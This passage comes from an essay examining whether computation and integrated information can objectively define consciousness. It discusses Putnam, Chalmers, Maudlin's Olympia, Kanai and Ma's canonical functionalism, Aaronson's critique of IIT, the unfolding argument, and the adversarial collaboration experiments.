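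The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's claim that each state determines the next assumes we already know what the surroundings will be like during the next minute, and Chalmers points out that this is cheating. Second, most automata have rules that a given run never uses. If an automaton has a rule that C leads to D, but C never comes up between 12:00 and 12:07, then nothing about the rock corresponds to that rule. Putnam has matched the rock to a record of one run, which Chalmers calls a trace, and not to the automaton itself.

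After refuting the argument, Chalmers repairs it. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A mark on a rock could serve as the dial. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the states of the automaton's actual run. If that run never reaches some state C, the object's state when the dial is at 2 and the clock is at its first tick can stand for C, and later ticks can stand for the states that follow C. We can use further dial settings in the same way until every state of the automaton corresponds to some state of the object. All the automaton's rules then hold reliably, including those its actual run never uses, so anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

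Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too crude to describe a mind. Each one goes through a fixed sequence of states, like a videotape of someone's life, but people would have acted differently if different things had happened to them.

Adding inputs makes implementation much harder, because every state must have the right successor for every possible input. Putnam accepted that a rock would not meet this condition, and claimed only that a system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This would still be a problem for functionalism. Suppose one automaton outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Putnam's claim implies that any system implementing one of them implements both, but surely only the second tests for primes.

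Putnam's own construction fails here too, but Chalmers again shows that a modified version works. If the simple machine also has a dial and records all its inputs, then each possible history leaves it in a distinct physical state, and we can map each of those states to the state the prime tester would be in after the same history. All the conditionals are then true, so the simple machine implements the prime tester. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks "we are stuck with it". By the same reasoning, two people who behave alike would have to be mentally alike as long as both carried a video camera and a dial. A giant lookup table, which stores an output for every possible series of inputs, might also implement any automaton whose behaviour it copied.

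Chalmers solves this by giving the automaton's states an internal structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state is a list of values, such as the contents of the cells in a grid, and a rule determines how each value changes. To implement it, a system needs a separate physical part for each item on the list, and the parts must change correctly from every combination of values. Ten parts with two possible values each already have 1,024 combinations. Neither a record of past inputs nor a rock has ten parts that affect one another in the required way. He argues that very few physical systems will implement a complex automaton of this kind.

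The restriction is objective because it mentions only parts, causes and possible inputs. But it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, since the gate behaves correctly as either in every possible case. It also makes a system's computations depend on things that never happen. Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defending a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers can agree and say that a trace isn't enough for a mind. But he then has to explain why someone's feelings between 12:00 and 12:07 should depend on what their brain would have done if something else had happened.

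### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already built an argument around this problem. He claims that the following three statements cannot all be true:

- *Sufficiency.* For any experience, such as a toothache, there is some program and some input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience.
- *Necessity.* Only a system that performs a nontrivial computation can have the experience.
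- *Supervenience.* What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so adding an inert object that has no effect on the system makes no difference.

The argument uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. Maudlin imagines one called Klara, made of clockwork and perhaps as big as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. Suppose running a certain program on a certain arrangement of troughs gives Klara a toothache.

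Since the program and the starting arrangement are fixed, we can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit, in what order, and what she will do to each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order of her visits. If she returns to one, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so their water levels always match. A simple mechanical arm can now do everything Klara did by moving from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others. But the arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. It isn't performing any nontrivial computation, so by *necessity* it has no toothache.

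Maudlin then adds machinery that makes the arm part of a real computer. Each trough gets a float and its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds in the state the original Klara would have been in at that point. If a trough contains the wrong amount of water when the arm arrives, the float pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. She responds correctly to any arrangement of the troughs, so she is running Klara's program, and by *sufficiency* she has a toothache when she runs it on the original arrangement.

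During that run, though, none of the floats moves and every copy of Klara stays still. Only the arm and the latches that release the floats are active. By *supervenience*, connecting the motionless copies can't have made a difference to whether there was a toothache, but the other two statements imply that it did.

Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on the intuition that water troughs can't feel pain, so a functionalist can't answer him by dismissing that intuition. Requiring separate parts, as Chalmers does, wouldn't obviously help either. Engineers could take a network with many interacting parts and replace each part with a device that replays its recorded activity. Each device would also have an idle backup that takes over if it receives an unexpected signal.

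*Conscious Computations* objects that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a system actually performs. This distinction would help if we could say that Olympia and Klara perform different computations on the original input. But then running the same program would not be enough to have the same experience, and functionalists would need to say what else is required.

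Another reply is that Olympia's physical activity does differ from the arm's, because she would respond differently to other inputs. Maudlin compares this to moving a pinball bumper that the ball never touches, which changes where other balls would have gone but not what this ball does.

A functionalist's best option is probably to reject *supervenience*. The jammed copies of Klara are physical objects, and a complete physical description of Olympia would include them, so a definition can count Olympia as conscious and the arm as unconscious and still be objective. But such a definition fits our intuitions less well. Unhooking a chain that nothing was ever going to pull would stop Olympia from fully implementing the program, so it might end her toothache without affecting anything that moved. Pain seems to be something that happens, unlike a disposition such as fragility, which a glass has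 because of what would happen if someone dropped it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this worry among fourteen types of objection to digital consciousness. It is a serious drawback, though people are surely less certain that idle machinery makes no difference to Olympia's pain than that rocks feel nothing.

### Does computation need a conscious interpreter?

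In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner attacks the objectivity of computation more directly, arguing that computation exists only where a conscious being interprets a physical process. If so, we can't explain consciousness as a kind of computation, because computation already depends on consciousness.

Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, begins with the standard account of how a machine implements a computation. The machine moves from physical state p to physical state p′, and a mapping f assigns these to abstract states A and A′. The machine implements the computation if the computation's rules also lead from A to A′. Lerchner thinks that abstract states are concepts, such as "red", which a creature can form only by having many experiences and finding what they have in common. He thinks the mapping is an association in the mind of whoever decided what the machine's states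 would stand for, whom he calls the "mapmaker". On his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can there be computation, whereas functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness.

He accepts that a transistor can settle into a stable voltage without anyone's help, but voltages vary continuously, and someone has to decide which range counts as the symbol "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, yet it doesn't change the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. He also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under different mappings, the series could represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of stock market prices, and nothing about the voltages determines which. *The Abstraction Fallacy* allows that an artificial system might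 be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

The melody example shows that voltages don't have a meaning of their own, but functionalists don't need them to. Block's toy definition of pain mentions skin damage, cries, wrinkled brows and causes, and none of these requires an interpreter. The melody example also involves a single sequence of states, as Putnam's rock did, and Chalmers had already explained why matching a single sequence isn't enough for implementation. People may well need experiences to form the concept of computation, but it doesn't follow that computation itself depends on experience, since planets existed before there were minds to form the concept of a planet.

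Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. That is true, but a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and he doesn't infer that brains feel nothing. He would say that in a brain the physical process itself makes up the experience. A functionalist can say the same about the organisation of the physical process, so we can't tell from this argument which of them is right.

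### Causal structure without labels

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) answer Lerchner by separating a system's labels from its causal structure. Engineers can choose whether to call a high voltage "1", but once they specify which voltages count as high, the label doesn't affect whether a high voltage opens the next gate. According to intrinsic computational functionalism, if consciousness is computational, it depends only on structure that a system has regardless of what anyone calls its states.

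Ma and Kanai propose two necessary conditions for a property to be relevant to consciousness, though they don't determine which structures are conscious. First, renaming the system's variables must not change the property, just as swapping the x-axis and the y-axis doesn't change a triangle's angles. Second, the property must depend on how the variables constrain one another, as shown by the effects of intervening on them. A recording fails the second condition because altering one frame has no effect on the next.

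The first condition handles the logic gate well. "AND" and "OR" are names for the same structure under different labels. The gate's output takes one of its two possible values only when both inputs do, whichever value we call "true".

*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a mathematical recipe for finding such a structure. It starts from the idea that a state is defined by what it makes possible. For example, the state of an elevator with its doors open at floor 3 is defined by how the elevator would respond to each sequence of button presses, regardless of whether relays or software keep track of that state.

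To make this precise, take a machine with a starting state and a set of possible inputs. Let o(x) be its output in state x, and let d(x, w) be the state it reaches from x after a finite sequence of inputs w. The future behaviour of x is then given by the function

F(x, w) = o(d(x, w)).

States x and y are equivalent if F(x, w) = F(y, w) for every input sequence w, including the empty one, so that no series of inputs could reveal a difference between them. Discarding the states that the machine can't reach from its starting state, and then merging equivalent states, gives what Kanai and Ma call the *canonical functional structure*.

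Merging equivalent states never causes a conflict. Two equivalent states x and y have the same output, since otherwise the empty sequence would distinguish them. They also lead to equivalent states after any input i. If some sequence w distinguished those next states, then i followed by w would distinguish x from y.

Their example is a machine with four states and the inputs 0 and 1:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
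|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

If the machine starts in state a, its output shows whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. The difference between a and b never affects the output, and neither does the difference between c and d. Merging each pair leaves two states, Even and Odd. An input of 0 keeps the machine in its current state, and an input of 1 switches it to the other.

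Kanai and Ma's main theorem is that if two machines give the same output after every sequence of inputs, then their canonical structures are identical apart from the names of the states. This is because we can construct the canonical structure from the behaviour alone. Let B(u) be the output after the sequence u. The canonical state after u is the function that gives B(uv) for each further sequence v. Two sequences lead to the same canonical state exactly when every further sequence gives the same output after both. The mathematics is close to standard results about automata, but using it to specify what functionalists should be talking about is new.

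Putnam could group the rock's states however he liked, whereas here the machine's possible behaviour determines the grouping. But the theorem also implies that a lookup table with the same outputs as a brain in every possible situation has the same canonical structure as the brain, even if it works completely differently. Chalmers noticed this problem in 1996. Any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton, so if only the simplest automaton matters, functionalism becomes almost the same as behaviourism.

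In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) admit that their first construction is incomplete for this reason. They now also consider intervening on a system's internal parts and measuring them. They count states as equivalent only if no combination of inputs, interventions and measurements would reveal a difference.

They illustrate the change with a system that has two internal variables, x and y, each 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and the current input differ and 0 otherwise. The output is x. One machine does this with two registers, which it overwrites at each step. A second, "unfolded" machine has a new pair of components for each time step, and signals travel only forwards. A third just looks up the output in a table.

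All three machines can produce the same outputs, at least for input sequences up to some fixed length. But if an engineer holds the y register of the first machine at 0, its output will be 0 from the next step onwards. No single component of the unfolded machine plays the role of y, so the engineer would have to hold a series of components at 0. The table may contain nothing that corresponds to y. Unlike the original structure, the enriched one therefore distinguishes all three machines.

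### Who chooses the interface?

This mathematics assumes that we have already chosen which inputs, outputs and interventions to consider. Different choices can give different answers for the same machine, even when each describes it correctly. In the four-state example, the canonical structure has two states because the only output is "even" or "odd". If a sensor also showed which of the four states the machine was in, none of them would be equivalent and the canonical structure would have four states. If we could observe only that the machine was switched on, all four would be equivalent and the canonical structure would have one state.

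The level of description raises a similar problem. Imagine a gate with three voltage levels, whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose we sort the levels into two groups and treat the higher group as "true". If we group medium with low, the gate computes AND, because its output is high only when both inputs are high. If we group medium with high, it computes OR, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Going from medium to high is a change of state on the first grouping but not on the second, so this time the difference is more than a matter of names. Yet we can use either grouping to correctly predict how the gate will respond to every input.

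Ma and Kanai concede that a system does not determine its own boundary, variables or interventions, and that scientists have to choose these on theoretical grounds. They argue that these choices are not arbitrary because, unlike labels, they can turn out to be wrong. For example, stimulating the brain might not produce the effects predicted by a proposed way of dividing it, whereas calling a voltage "red" predicts nothing. Once scientists have chosen well, the system's dynamics can determine the right level of detail, which could be the level at which setting the system's state gives the most information about what it will do next.

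In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) agree with Lerchner. They argue that the physical facts alone never determine how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary, even if we describe computation in terms of real mechanisms.

Ma and Kanai are right that experiments can rule out false descriptions, but several true ones may remain. For example, we might make accurate predictions by describing a brain in terms of either single neurons or groups of neurons. To find out which level matters for consciousness, researchers can compare brain activity with what people report. With an unfamiliar machine, they would first have to know whether its reports meant anything. In their follow-up, Kanai and Ma make the stronger claim that a theory can help us discover a system's intrinsic divisions but doesn't make them intrinsic. But they allow that a system may have intrinsic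 divisions at several levels, and they treat which of these is relevant to consciousness as a separate question.

A definition of consciousness could settle that further question. On one such definition, a system is conscious if *any* division that passes Kanai and Ma's tests gives it the right structure. Whether such a division exists is a fact about the system, and doesn't depend on anyone having noticed it. But a brain might then contain many overlapping conscious systems, one for each division that qualifies. A definition could avoid this overlap by including a formula that picks out a single level of description. However, different formulas can pick out different levels, and Kanai and Ma accept that the choice between them depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

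With either kind of definition, implementation is objective enough for the purpose, because two engineers who correctly apply the same definition to the same laptop will reach the same verdict. But if their definitions single out different levels, they may disagree about whether the laptop is conscious, even though they agree about every voltage in it.

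## Integrated information: a definition by causal structure

A definition that singles out one level of description needs a formula for choosing that level. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi first proposed in 2004, provides such a formula. According to IIT, a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, regardless of what it does for anyone outside it. The theory includes a numerical measure of these effects, and a simplified version of the measure is easy to calculate by hand. This makes it unusually easy to look for counterexamples to IIT, and critics have found some striking ones.

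### From experience to physical conditions

Tononi starts from what experience is like, rather than from what minds do, as functionalists do, and asks what a physical system would need to have any experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of his theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They take it as certain that experience exists, and add five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these properties axioms and match each one with a postulate, which is a condition on the physical system. Their example of an experience is that of someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body.

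| Axiom | In the bedroom | Condition on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The experience exists for the person who has it | The system's parts must affect one another |
| Information | The wall is a wall, and it is white | The system's present state must point to one particular earlier state and one later state |
| Integration | The person sees the left and right sides of the room together | Cutting the system into parts must weaken those links |
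| Exclusion | The scene includes the whole view in front, but not the wall behind | The system must have definite borders |
| Composition | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of parts must have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

The conditions don't follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation", and it is easier to accept for some axioms than for others. It is most doubtful for exclusion. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend much of the theory but admit that this axiom isn't obvious from introspection. Even if every experience has definite borders, we can't infer from that where to draw the borders of the physical system. Under the theory, the system is the set of parts with the most integrated information, on the principle that "what exists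 is what exists the most". Someone could accept all five axioms and prefer a different rule.

With that rule, the definition is:

*A system is conscious if and only if it has some integrated information, and more of it than any other system that shares parts with it.*

### Measuring integration

Aaronson works with a simplified form of an early version of the measure. Take a system of n variables that all update at the same moment, each getting a new value that depends on the old ones. Divide the variables into two groups, A and B. To find out how much A affects B, hold the variables in B at their present values, choose the values in A at random, and see how unpredictable B's next values are. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which is log₂ k bits when there are k equally likely results. This gives the *effective information* from A to B, or EI(A→B). Adding the effective information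 in the other direction gives the total for that division:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

For example, suppose two on/off switches swap positions every second. Randomising either one makes the other equally likely to be on or off next, which is 1 bit in each direction, so the total is 2 bits. If each switch keeps its own position instead, neither affects the other and the total is 0.

A larger system can be split in many ways, and its Φ depends on the weakest split, because a system is not well integrated if it can be split into two groups that have little effect on each other. But the smallest total often comes from splitting off a single variable, simply because one variable can't carry much information. Tononi therefore divides each total by the number of variables in the smaller group and finds the split with the lowest result. Φ is the original total for that split.

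### Aaronson's matrix

Aaronson's counterexample works for any number of variables divisible by four. With n = 4, let each variable be a whole number from 0 to 100, and let the arithmetic wrap round after 100, as hours do on a clock. In mathematical terms, we are working modulo the prime p = 101. The system updates as follows:

new x₁ = new x₂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

new x₃ = new x₄ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄

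The coefficients in each line are successive powers of one number, first 1 and then 2. A matrix with rows of this kind is a Vandermonde matrix. Here each row appears twice.

Put x₁ and x₂ in group A, and x₃ and x₄ in group B. If we hold B fixed and choose A at random, the new x₃ is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, and the new x₄ is always the same as the new x₃. There are therefore 101 equally likely results, so EI(A→B) = log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits. The other direction gives the same answer, and the total is about 13.3 bits. There are six other ways to divide the variables:

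| Division | Total | Total ÷ size of smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ from x₃, x₄ | 13.3 | 6.66 |
| x₁, x₃ from x₂, x₄ | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| x₁, x₄ from x₂, x₃ | 26.6 | 13.3 |
| Any one variable from the other three (four ways) | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The first division has the lowest figure in the last column, so Φ is about 13.3 bits.

For this kind of system, Φ = (n/2) log₂ p if p is a large enough prime. This is half the information the system can hold, and it grows without limit as n grows. With 1,000 variables and a prime above 1,000, Φ is more than 4,900 bits. Aaronson estimates that with about 10¹⁴ variables, which existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain. Yet the system only multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, and DVD players use closely related mathematics to correct errors.

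Aaronson repeated the rows because the original formula has no rule for breaking ties. If the four rows contain the powers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, every division gives 13.3 in the last column, but the totals are 13.3 for some divisions and 26.6 for others, so Φ has no definite value. Repeating rows makes the system less integrated, which gives it a definite, large Φ. Aaronson reasonably suspects that a formula with this property doesn't measure anything fundamental.

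One objection is that a matrix is only an abstraction. In a later blog post, *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson reports Tononi's view that only a physical circuit has a Φ. A real circuit might have much less Φ, since each gate connects to only a few others. But engineers can build sparse networks, called expanders, in which any moderately sized group of gates feeds into a larger group. Aaronson didn't calculate Φ for such a circuit in detail but was confident it would be large, and Tononi didn't dispute this.

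### The current version

Albantakis and colleagues have since changed nearly every step of the calculation. They begin with a system in state s and ask how strongly that state points to some next state t. Their measure is

p(t | s) × log₂ [p(t | s) / p(t)],

where p(t | s) is the probability that s leads to t, and p(t) is the probability of reaching t from a state chosen at random. Suppose p(t) is 1/16. If s always leads to t, the result is log₂ 16 = 4. If s leads to t only half the time, the result is ½ × log₂ 8 = 1.5. A similar formula measures how strongly the present state points back to an earlier one.

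The next step is to cut the system and see how much weaker these links become. A cut may divide the system into more than two parts, and it may block influence in one direction only. The theory's measure of integration, now written φₛ, is the loss at the weakest cut, after an adjustment for how many connections each cut affects. If several cuts tie for weakest, φₛ is the greatest loss among them. If the losses for causes and effects differ, the smaller one counts. A system in which signals travel only forwards always has a φₛ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones.

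In this version, φₛ determines which systems are conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness they have. Φ adds up the contributions of all the groups of parts within the system and of the overlaps between their causes and effects. One simulated ring of six units has a Φ of 7.65, while six units in a more varied lattice have a Φ of 6,747.

The new formula gives the four variables in Aaronson's example almost no integration as a whole. Because of the repeated rows, each state that the system can reach has 101² = 10,201 possible predecessors, so the present state makes no single predecessor likely, and φₛ is less than 0.003. But the theory also applies to smaller groups of variables. If we hold x₂ and x₄ fixed, each state of x₁ and x₃ has exactly one predecessor, and blocking the influence of either variable makes the other completely unpredictable. Their φₛ is therefore at least log₂ 101,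 or 6.66. The same happens in larger versions if we take one variable from each identical pair. The revision therefore changes which part of the system counts as conscious without answering the objection.

### Does every system have an answer?

IIT treats the choice of level in the same way as the choice of borders. We consider every way of dividing a system into units, every length of time step and every way of sorting the units' conditions into states, and use the combination that gives the highest φₛ. If this worked, two engineers who applied the theory correctly to the same laptop would have to agree. Whether they called a high voltage "true" or "false" would make no difference, since the labels don't change any of the probabilities.

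But Barrett and colleagues argue that the calculation is not well defined for real physical systems. It requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, and at many levels of description no such probability exists. For example, suppose a lamp alternates between two seconds on and two seconds off. If we know only that it is on now, we can't say whether it will be on a second from now, because that depends on how long it has already been on. We would have to assume something about its history, and IIT doesn't specify what. The brain has the same problem at the levels neuroscientists normally use. Since IIT requires comparing all levels, a few undefined ones make the whole comparison undefined.

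Another problem is that the formulas start by treating all of a unit's states as equally likely. That makes no sense for a quantity that varies continuously without fixed limits, which is how neuroscientists usually treat the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the theory in terms of continuous fields, like those of fundamental physics, but nobody has yet done this in full.

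These problems are more serious for a definition than the difficulty of the arithmetic, because a quantity can be objective even if no one ever calculates it, but not if its formula has no definite value. The arithmetic is enormous too. Six units have 63 possible groups, and there can be up to 2⁶³ − 1 relations among them, which is more than nine quintillion. At present, IIT defines consciousness only for idealised networks, and does not yet determine whether a snail, or even a person, is conscious.

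### The conscious grid

In a reply to Aaronson, Tononi agreed that a large expander made of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. He added that a plain square grid of XOR gates, which is not an expander, would be conscious too.

The Φ of a square grid of n gates is roughly √n, since dividing the grid down the middle cuts about √n connections. A single row of gates can be divided by cutting one connection, however long the row is. So a million gates would have a Φ of around a thousand if arranged in a square grid, but almost none if arranged in a single row.

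Aaronson objects that IIT implies that a big enough grid of gates is far more conscious than a human being, while a row of the same gates is hardly conscious at all. IIT also implies that many simple things are slightly conscious, but he doesn't object to that.

Besides appealing to the history of science, Tononi relies on the axioms and postulates. Aaronson is more certain that a toaster isn't conscious than he is of any of them, and he doesn't see how they lead to Φ rather than some other quantity. If they did, the formula shouldn't have needed so many revisions. Albantakis and colleagues have partly answered this by showing that the measure in the current version is the only one with three properties they think the theory requires. But the measure is only one part of the formula. The rules for making cuts, adjusting for their size and breaking ties still involve choices, some of which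 earlier versions made differently.

The charge that Tononi trusts common sense about the cerebellum but not about the grid is harder to answer. IIT gives the cerebellum little integration because its modules have few connections between them. A reader of Aaronson's blog defended Tononi by arguing that he needs only the narrower claim that the cerebellum isn't part of the consciousness people report. Surgeons can establish this by removing it and asking the patient, without any intuition about what the cerebellum itself might feel. Aaronson answered that the evidence supports IIT as a general theory only if we may infer that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, and that we could then surely infer the same about the grid.

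The reader's defence does clear Tononi of inconsistency. IIT doesn't imply that the cerebellum is completely unconscious, since Albantakis and colleagues allow that brain regions outside the main conscious system might form many tiny conscious systems. But on this reading the cerebellum is evidence only about where one conscious system inside a human head ends, and not evidence that a grid of logic gates is conscious.

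Tononi's most original argument is about staring at a blank wall. The experience contains many places, each to the left of some and above others, even though it seems empty, and we are aware of these relations without working them out. He thinks something in the brain must account for these relations, and that a grid is well suited to do so. Barrett and colleagues explain that any connected patch of units in a grid forms a whole that can't be divided without breaking a connection, while two separate patches don't form such a whole. The connected patches overlap in the same way as regions of a visual scene. Grid-like networks are common at the back of the cortex, where much of vision takes place. No other major theory has a comparable account of why space feels extended.

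This may well show that grids of neurons contribute to our experience of space, but it doesn't follow that a grid could have the experience by itself. A projector's lens explains much about the shape of the picture, but it can't produce a picture without the rest of the projector.

Barrett and colleagues respond to the grid differently, by denying that a high Φ simply means a lot of consciousness. If all the gates are inactive, the grid stays in the same state, so its experience never changes. That experience is also only of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. They conclude that such a grid is minimally conscious, no matter how large, and admit that even this may seem counterintuitive.

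The reply makes the inactive grid easier to accept, but Aaronson's matrix isn't an inactive grid. Aaronson points out that if we apply the matrix repeatedly, using each result as the next input, the system's state generally keeps changing. The variables also aren't arranged like points in space, so there is no particular reason to think the system would experience only emptiness.

A simpler response is to say that conscious systems must have a high Φ, but that not everything with a high Φ is conscious. Virgil Griffith, who had worked on IIT for years as a doctoral student of Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, recommended this in letters that Aaronson published. It avoids attributing consciousness to grids and matrices. However, it turns IIT from a definition into a single requirement, and somebody would still have to find the others. It also implies, oddly, that a simulation of a human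 brain might be conscious if it ran on a square grid of gates but could never be conscious on a machine that stored everything on a one-dimensional tape, even if both behaved identically.

### The unfolding argument

If two systems behave identically but only one is conscious according to IIT, it is hard to see how any experiment could show that IIT is right. Albantakis and colleagues give a small example of three circuits that each count eight coins and then open a gate. The circuits go through the same sequence of eight internal states, apart from the labels, but their units are connected differently, so the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second a Φ of 3.64. The third has no feedback between some of its units, so as a whole it has no integrated information and splits into two smaller systems.

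Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this kind of case into a general objection. Its targets are theories that make consciousness depend on how the parts of a system interact, such as IIT. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they interpret with the help of people's reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and vice versa.
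3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems except by measuring what happens inside them.
4. Measurements of what happens inside can't be used to decide which one is conscious, because the connection between brain activity and consciousness is what the theory is supposed to explain.
5. So if the system without feedback is conscious, IIT is false, and if it isn't, no experiment can confirm this.

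The second step relies on theorems showing that neural networks with and without feedback can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Networks without feedback often need many more neurons, because extra layers replace the loops, as in Kanai and Ma's unfolded machine. An unfolded copy of a person's brain would report a toothache just as the original does, but IIT implies that the copy would feel nothing.

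The fourth step is the weakest. Scientists can't start by assuming that some kind of brain activity *is* consciousness, but they can find out which kinds accompany it in people who can report their experiences, and then look for those kinds in other cases. The test in which unresponsive patients imagine playing tennis works this way. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post, summarises a similar published reply. According to the reply, what we know about the inside of a human being is legitimate evidence, and the argument assumes behaviourism.

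If the fourth step were right, it would also rule out many theories that Doerig and colleagues weren't criticizing. For example, a giant lookup table could give the same outputs as a brain with a global workspace without having a workspace, so by the same reasoning no experiment could support global workspace theory. Because the argument would eliminate most theories of consciousness, it doesn't reveal a fault specific to IIT.

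Supporters of IIT add that in our own case we needn't rely on behaviour. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) proposes to judge the theory by how well it explains "our own experience and our own brain", and then to extend it to other systems. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT undermines this evidence. They argue that if the unfolded copy of a person makes the same reports without any experience, as IIT implies, then consciousness has no effect on what anyone says, and we can't trust reports about experience, including those on which Tononi based the axioms.

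This goes too far. An actor can scream without being in pain, but it doesn't follow that pain never makes anyone scream. Likewise, an unfolded copy might describe a toothache because of its extra layers, while the original describes one because it has a toothache. But reports are not enough to show that IIT is right about the copy. We would have to extend the theory from people to a very different kind of system, and a rival that agreed with IIT about every person could disagree about the copy.

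The argument weakens IIT's intuitive fit but not its objectivity, since the two systems are physically different and a definition may treat them differently. Albantakis and colleagues accept that an ordinary digital computer could behave exactly like a person but experience nothing, or almost nothing, because its hardware has the wrong structure. People are less sure whether such a computer is conscious than whether a rock is. But it is strange to call a grid of XOR gates conscious and not a machine that can discuss its feelings at length, and stranger still that a computer's simulation of the same grid would not be conscious.

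### Evidence from brains

Most experiments connected with IIT test a weaker idea than its definition of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which defines consciousness by identifying it with the theory's mathematical quantities in every physical system, from "weak" IIT, which only uses integration and information to explain differences between conscious and unconscious states in particular situations.

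The best-known evidence for IIT comes from stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording the electrical response. In conscious people the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is local and much more uniform. Researchers summarise the difference in a single number, the perturbational complexity index, which also helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries. The result is valuable, and researchers might never have looked for it without IIT, but it fits global workspace theory about as well.

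The index also doesn't measure Φ, even roughly. Barrett and colleagues compare it to using a country's economic output as an indication of its standard of living. Physicists can calculate the error when they use Newton's theory to approximate Einstein's, but nobody can calculate how far the index is from a brain's Φ, because Φ has no defined value for a brain.

A larger experiment tested IIT against global workspace theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Supporters of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories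 of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside the skull.

Neither theory's main prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, both when an image appeared and when it vanished. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the second burst was missing, although the same places had responded strongly when the image appeared. Supporters of IIT expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as the image was shown. The researchers didn't find this synchronisation and declined to name a winner.

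The missing synchronisation counts against IIT's account of vision, but it is weak evidence against the definition. Nobody can calculate φₛ for a brain, so supporters based the prediction on assumptions about which region has the highest φₛ and how its activity would show up in the recordings. Either assumption could be wrong. For the same reason, finding the synchronisation wouldn't have shown that grids are conscious. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly concludes from the unfolding argument that finding the brain activity that accompanies consciousness is not enough to validate a theory like IIT.

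Researchers bitterly dispute whether IIT is scientific at all. In September 2023, a few months after the experiment's first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. Many of them argued again in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025 that its core claims are metaphysical and lack empirical support. Tononi and colleagues replied with a list of sixteen studies they consider tests of those claims. In a survey of 60 researchers who had published on the subject, 8% fully agreed with the letter and 20% didn't agree at all.

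The criticism is reasonable for strong IIT, because no current experiment can check its claims about logic gates. But IIT's supporters agreed in advance on how the theory could fail and then helped to publish an unfavourable result, so "pseudoscience" is a poor description of it. If IIT successfully predicted human experiences in detail, as in Grietzer's example of the rose, its conclusion about the grid would also be more credible. Its account of visual space is a small step in that direction.

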